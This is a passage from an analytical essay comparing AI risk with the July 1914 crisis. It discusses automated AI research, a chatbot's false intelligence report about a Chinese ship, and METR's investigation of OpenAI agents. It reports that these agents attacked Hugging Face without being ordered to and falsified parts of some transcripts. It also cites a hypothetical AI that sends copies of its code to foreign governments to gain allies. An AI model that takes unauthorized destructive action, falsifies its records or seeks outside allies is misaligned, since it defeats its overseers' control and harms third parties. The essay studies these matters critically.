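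But executives had to approve the conditions for this. They paid for the computing power, and they or their managers set the rules for which changes could go ahead without a person's help. They also had an index that could serve as a warning, so they could have agreed in advance to stop work for a review if the index reached a set level. If they discussed such a limit and rejected it, that was a decision, even though work continued as before. Amodei's proposed waiting period would force companies to make this kind of choice before each much stronger model helped to build the next.

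It is also unclear what the company's leaders believe is happening. At the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with October's finding of no significant speed-up. They could both be true if research is getting harder, so that AI's help only keeps progress at its old pace, or if the gains came after October.

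To choose between these readings, an outsider would need to know what counts as "steering". The 88 percent might include both a person who designs a change and one who glances at it and clicks a button. It also matters whether the other 12 percent includes code that trains new models or only routine maintenance. Having some teams work without AI for a month would show how much it speeds up research. For now the company could probably reverse course, because its staff still take part in most changes, though that would become harder if they got out of practice. On the present figures, this is the clearest example of drift of these cases, and also the one in which it is least certain that anything has gone wrong.

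### A Chinese ship and a false report

Torres's title, *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, refers to an event that CNN reported in September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated in the US military that spring during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two sources told CNN that armed troops were planning to board the ship, and two others said that military aircraft were already in the air. Then an analyst at special operations command found that the report had come from AI. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

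This account depends on four anonymous people who spoke to CNN, and the other outlets repeat CNN's report. Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times, and CNN could not find out what the cargo was. Even so, the four sources support a specific sequence of events, and I think the false report, the preparations and the cancellation are well enough established to count as a fourth case, but the near-war is not. One source said the report "almost started a war", but a war would have required China to answer a boarding with force and both governments to keep escalating.

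The people who planned the boarding could have taken the obvious step of confirming the cargo from another source first, but they apparently did not know that the report relied on a chatbot. Replaceability is high for the analyst who used it, which supports the case for drift. In January Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had launched a strategy to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. With so many users and such uneven rules, somebody was likely to pass on a serious error sooner or later.

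A case for decision could start with Hegseth, who promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". If one of those barriers was a rule that a second person must check a chatbot's findings, an identifiable official removed the protection that was missing in the spring. A commander who ordered the aircraft up without asking where the report came from also made a decision. The log of the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, the rules that applied to that analyst and any label on the report would help to settle this. The affair was reversible until somebody boarded the ship, and one person's check was enough to stop it. In 1914 Germany justified its declaration of war on France with an air raid that never happened, but by then its leaders had already chosen to fight. The American officers seem to have believed their report, so learning that it was false could still change their minds.

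### The records of 2026 and the records of 1914

The surviving evidence about the AI agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face is better than anything historians have about the statesmen of July 1914. METR's researchers worked with about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning as they produced it, whereas historians know Bethmann Hollweg's reasoning mainly from a diary that his secretary rewrote. But METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI models, which were often unreliable.

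The evidence about the people is far weaker. OpenAI and METR agreed that METR would not assess the company's safeguards or its response to the incident. The only evidence of what staff thought on 27 June or 7 July therefore comes from OpenAI's report on its own conduct, which resembles the coloured books of 1914. Some of OpenAI's admissions, such as the advice to let the June test continue, are more credible because they are damaging. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. But it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

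Others have asked for more. Hugging Face's chief executive wants OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report wants neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American transport accident investigators. Without something like that, a reader of the transcripts will see hundreds of agents making choices and hardly any people, much as a historian who reads only the German files will see Germany's leaders making all the decisions.

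We have less evidence in the other cases. Anthropic has published its new policy and its reasons, but not the discussions that led to them. Google DeepMind has released totals without the underlying records. For 1914 we have minutes in which Tisza objects and the other ministers answer him, and nothing comparable is public for any of these companies.

After 1918, defeat and revolution opened many government files. Subpoenas and lawsuits may open some company files sooner. Each side in a lawsuit will choose documents that help it, but historians of 1914 learned a good deal by comparing rival selections. A bigger problem is that executives may write fewer messages if they expect a court to read them. Anyone who argued against restarting the tests on 7 July may have done so in an unrecorded call.

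## Where does the comparison with 1914 fail?

Throughout July 1914, Sir Edward Grey compared the crisis with the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, when he had brought the great powers' ambassadors together in London and no great power had gone to war. On 9 July he told the German ambassador that he would continue the policy he had followed during those wars. He planned to let the crisis come to a head and then call the ambassadors together again. H. H. Asquith, the prime minister, trusted this plan enough to leave the diplomacy to him.

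### Grey and the Balkan precedent

A 2018 study of Grey's diplomacy argues that comparing July 1914 with the crisis of 1912 misled him and helped to bring on the war. The London conference had settled some details, but on this account peace had held because Russia, in each earlier crisis, had finally declined to risk war for its Balkan clients. By 1914 Russia was less likely to hold back. Vladimir Kokovtsov, the premier who had argued against mobilization in 1912, had lost office in January, and in March the British ambassador reported that the Tsar and most of his advisers wanted a firmer policy. Austria-Hungary was weaker and more desperate, and its ministers had hated the earlier conference. Grey later said that a new conference could have started work at a day's notice, but in 1912 the powers had taken three weeks to agree to meet.

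According to the study, the comparison did damage in two ways. First, it encouraged Grey to do very little for most of July, although he thought the situation dangerous. He did not raise it in cabinet until 24 July, and he spent that weekend in the country. Second, when he proposed his conference, he asked the powers to suspend "active military operations" but not mobilization, partly because he thought this would make Russia more willing to attend. The Russians could therefore continue the preparations that so angered the Kaiser when he learned of them on 30 July. Russia was mobilizing by 31 July, when Grey suggested something that might have tempted Vienna earlier. Under his proposal, four powers would undertake to get Austria-Hungary full satisfaction from Serbia, short of infringing Serbia's sovereignty or territory, while everyone stopped preparing for war.

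Other historians blame Grey less. Otte credits him with real leadership but thinks he could not have swayed Berlin, Paris or St Petersburg. Mombauer considers him peripheral to the outbreak of war, and doubts that the British could have seen how 1914 differed, because Vienna and Berlin were so secretive. The secrecy argument is weak, because many of the warning signs concerned Russia and were in Grey's own dispatches. But the Russian ministers agreed on their first measures on 24 July, before Grey had proposed anything, so his proposal cannot have caused them. At most he missed a chance to press them to wait, and nobody knows whether they would have listened. The study itself calls British policy only a contributing cause, and one that may not have been necessary for the war.

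Grey may have cared mainly about keeping Russia's friendship. If so, the precedent only gave him a respectable reason for what he would have done anyway.

### How writers have used 1914 for AI

People who compare AI with 1914 can make either mistake. Neiberg (2018) warns in *Rethinking the “Lessons” of the First World War* that we often search the past for lessons that support what we already believe.

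Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, wonders whether the present feels like the months before August 1914, and whether we are "sleepwalking towards disaster", driven by forces largely beyond our control. This is the drift reading, which draws more on the title of Clark's book than on its contents. Reiss also asks whether the present feels like the years before September 1939. But Hitler's attack on Poland was an unusually clear decision, so the two comparisons have little in common except a sense of dread.

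Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* attacks Amodei's proposal that democracies form an "entente" to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. The word recalls the Triple Entente, and the essay argues from 1914 that a small incident can draw in everyone once the world has divided into two armed blocs. Lloyd George explained the war in much the same way, and the conduct of Italy and Britain counts against both accounts. The essay's better argument, which does not depend on alliances, is that one country's defensive measures can look like aggression to another, which then arms in response.

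A post on the newsletter robertsdavidn relies on the railway timetables. It describes generals losing control of their mobilization plans, and compares this to the loss of control that people fear with AI. The Tsar's withdrawal of his first mobilization order is hard to reconcile with that account.

The reading of 1914 as a decision appears in warnings about a particular enemy. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Russia's Coming Window of Opportunity for World War III* describes German planners in 1914 looking for the moment of their greatest relative strength, and predicts that Russia will soon have such a moment. The essay is about a dangerous neighbour, not AI, but it shows how well a reading of 1914 can suit the writer's purpose. Current Affairs, which argues for international cooperation, instead describes a war that spread from a small incident.

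Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, has written about the origins of the First World War, but he compares AI with the late 1950s and early 1960s rather than 1914. In those years the superpowers nearly fought over Cuba, and Mafia families fought one another for control of their markets. He fears that China might move against Taiwan because the longer it waits, the more it risks an American cyberattack. Historians have attributed similar reasoning to Germany's generals in 1914. Because the superpowers eventually negotiated limits on their weapons after Cuba, his comparison makes an agreement on AI look achievable. A reader thinking of 1914 could take the same fear as a sign that war was coming.

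The comparison also risks circular reasoning. Gavin points out in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that many of the concepts scholars use to analyze crises, including preventive war and inadvertent escalation, draw heavily on what they think they learned from 1914. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland when they consider whether a government might attack a rival's AI programme. Any resemblance between their scenario and July 1914 therefore comes partly from the concepts they used, and it does not confirm the scenario.

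### The number of people who decide

Herwig attributes the decisions of 1914 to small groups of men in each capital, a few dozen people in total. The group that controls the most advanced AI may not be much larger. Ferguson counts around five leading companies, at most a dozen, and two superpowers. But far more people decide how to use AI. By May 2025, a single American system, Palantir's Maven, had more than 20,000 users in 35 military organizations. These larger numbers make drift more likely for harms from using AI, but they hardly affect the comparison with 1914 for harms from building the most powerful systems.

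The two cases also differ because one government's early refusal could have prevented a general war in 1914, whereas a single reckless developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues call the AI case an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most capable people.

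Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one project causes one is about 5 percent with five projects and about 52 percent with 72. As in the earlier model with ten actors, investigators could probably identify the developer responsible afterwards, but removing any one developer beforehand would barely have lowered the risk. The catastrophe would therefore partly fit both accounts.

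Most of the 72 projects probably never had the means to build such a system, so the smaller number is more realistic for now. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If they are right, AI will become less like 1914 in this respect over time.

### Five weeks and many years

The July Crisis lasted five weeks, whereas most accounts of AI catastrophe cover years. A longer period makes drift more likely because small steps have time to accumulate, but it also gives people more time to resist.

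This comparison is slightly unfair because it sets the last five weeks before the war against the whole course of AI development. In the years before 1914, alliances, Germany's war plan and Russia's two retreats over the Balkans had narrowed governments' later choices, though nobody had yet chosen war. Today's AI development has more in common with that period than with July 1914, which would correspond to some future confrontation.

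AI specialists disagree about a similar question. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the fast, competitive race. Drift would be the better guide to a long, ambiguous period, while a sudden confrontation would look more like July 1914 and might leave leaders even less time than they had then. Neiberg stresses that Austria-Hungary's 48-hour ultimatum left no time for the slow diplomacy that had settled earlier crises over months.

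### Thresholds and unfamiliar dangers

A declaration of war has a date and a signature, so everyone knows when peace has ended. AI has no equivalent, and Reiss notes that there is no consensus on what counts as unacceptable risk. This makes drift more likely, since people could pass a point of no return without anyone having to approve it.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because in 1914 the declarations of war came late and the earlier steps were ambiguous. The French ambassador in St Petersburg, for example, took Russia's "period preparatory to war" for the start of general mobilization. Grey asked Austria-Hungary and Russia not to cross the frontier, which put few limits on what their armies did behind it. His threshold was clear but came too late, and an agreed threshold for AI could fail in the same way if it applied only after the dangerous work was done.

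The leaders of 1914 also knew what war was, whereas nobody has experienced the loss of control over a superintelligent machine. Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains why declining states may fight, asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

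Unfamiliarity makes drift more likely because people who cannot picture a danger may approach it without any sense of having decided to. Rendall and colleagues observe that the disbelief that makes a war over superintelligence less likely may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control. Unfamiliarity is a much better excuse for an office manager who buys an AI product than for the head of a company that publishes warnings about extinction.

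Familiarity with war helped the leaders of 1914 less than one might expect. Neiberg recalls that many books of the time predicted an end to major wars, and that most Europeans expected any serious crisis to arise on the Rhine or in the North Sea. British and German sailors were drinking together at Kiel when the archduke arrived in Sarajevo. Strategists had prepared for different crises from the one they faced. People who plan for AI catastrophe could also prepare for the wrong crisis, even if they imagine the danger vividly.

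### Machines that may act

Moltke's timetable could limit what the Kaiser did, but it had no goals of its own. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways AI could affect a government's choice to go to war. An automated defence system could begin hostilities itself, for example by answering a cyberattack. Or a system could give leaders predictions and recommendations while they kept the final say. Erskine and Miller worry mostly that leaders will treat a machine's output as a considered judgement and hand over responsibility for the choice.

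Leaders deferred to experts in 1914 too, as Bethmann Hollweg did when he accepted the army's view of what was necessary. With AI, the habit could spread through thousands of offices and become a form of drift. An automated defence system is harder to classify as drift or decision, because somebody must decide to install it, perhaps years before, but a war could then begin without anyone choosing it that day.

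Erskine and Miller do not think the danger is AI escaping human control, partly because they believe language models only imitate judgement. They published this in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being ordered to. A more capable system might also look for human allies. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines one sending copies of its code to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. The largest difference from 1914 is that an AI could itself make the decision that starts a catastrophe. This favours the decision account, although historians of the July Crisis have only had to consider human decision-makers.

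### Choosing a case by how it ended

People study July 1914 because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often such crises end well. Suppose governments prepare secretly for war in 60 of 100 crises, and five of those 60 end in war while none of the other 40 do. Although 55 of the 60 crises with secret preparations end peacefully, someone who studied only the wars would find secret preparations every time and might conclude that they lead to war. The same problem affects every feature of 1914 that people look for in AI, including mutual fear, overconfidence and fear of a rival's growing strength.

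By the end of 1913, Grey and his officials had seen four Balkan crises that could have led to a great-power war. In the crisis of late 1912, Russia held back from more threatening mobilization measures largely because of Kokovtsov's advice. If he had failed and war had followed, historians would now be explaining the war of 1912, probably with many of the same causes they give for 1914.

Grey made the opposite mistake by crediting his own actions for a good outcome. Anyone who reasons from Cuba could make the same mistake. According to Rendall and colleagues, decades without nuclear war have led states to make it too, by behaving as if deterrence will never fail. Whether the steps before an outcome were drift or decisions, they look more dangerous than they were if it was bad and safer if it was good.

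The remedy is to compare crises that ended badly with similar ones that ended well. No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can make this comparison only for smaller incidents. They would need to record cases where somebody noticed a problem and stopped in time, as the American analyst did with the false report about the Chinese ship. Such cases are easy to lose because people have little reason to investigate an accident that did not happen.

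### What still carries over

The four tests still apply despite these differences, because they are questions about a particular step and do not assume that AI resembles 1914. But the answers may be quite different. For example, an investigator who asks whether another actor would have done the same may have to consider dozens of developers, or thousands of copies of one system.

The same ways of handling evidence also apply to AI accidents. An investigator should look for a second record of the accident, from a rival, a victim or an outside evaluator, rather than rely on the company's own report.

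Calculated risk may be the most useful idea to take from 1914, because it describes people who neither want a disaster nor stumble into one. But a gamble on AI differs from Bethmann Hollweg's because waiting can reduce the risk. He was betting on how the Russian government would react, and his generals told him that Germany's position was getting worse as he waited. A developer is betting partly on how its own system will behave, and it can learn more about that by testing the system for longer, although a rival may get ahead in the meantime.
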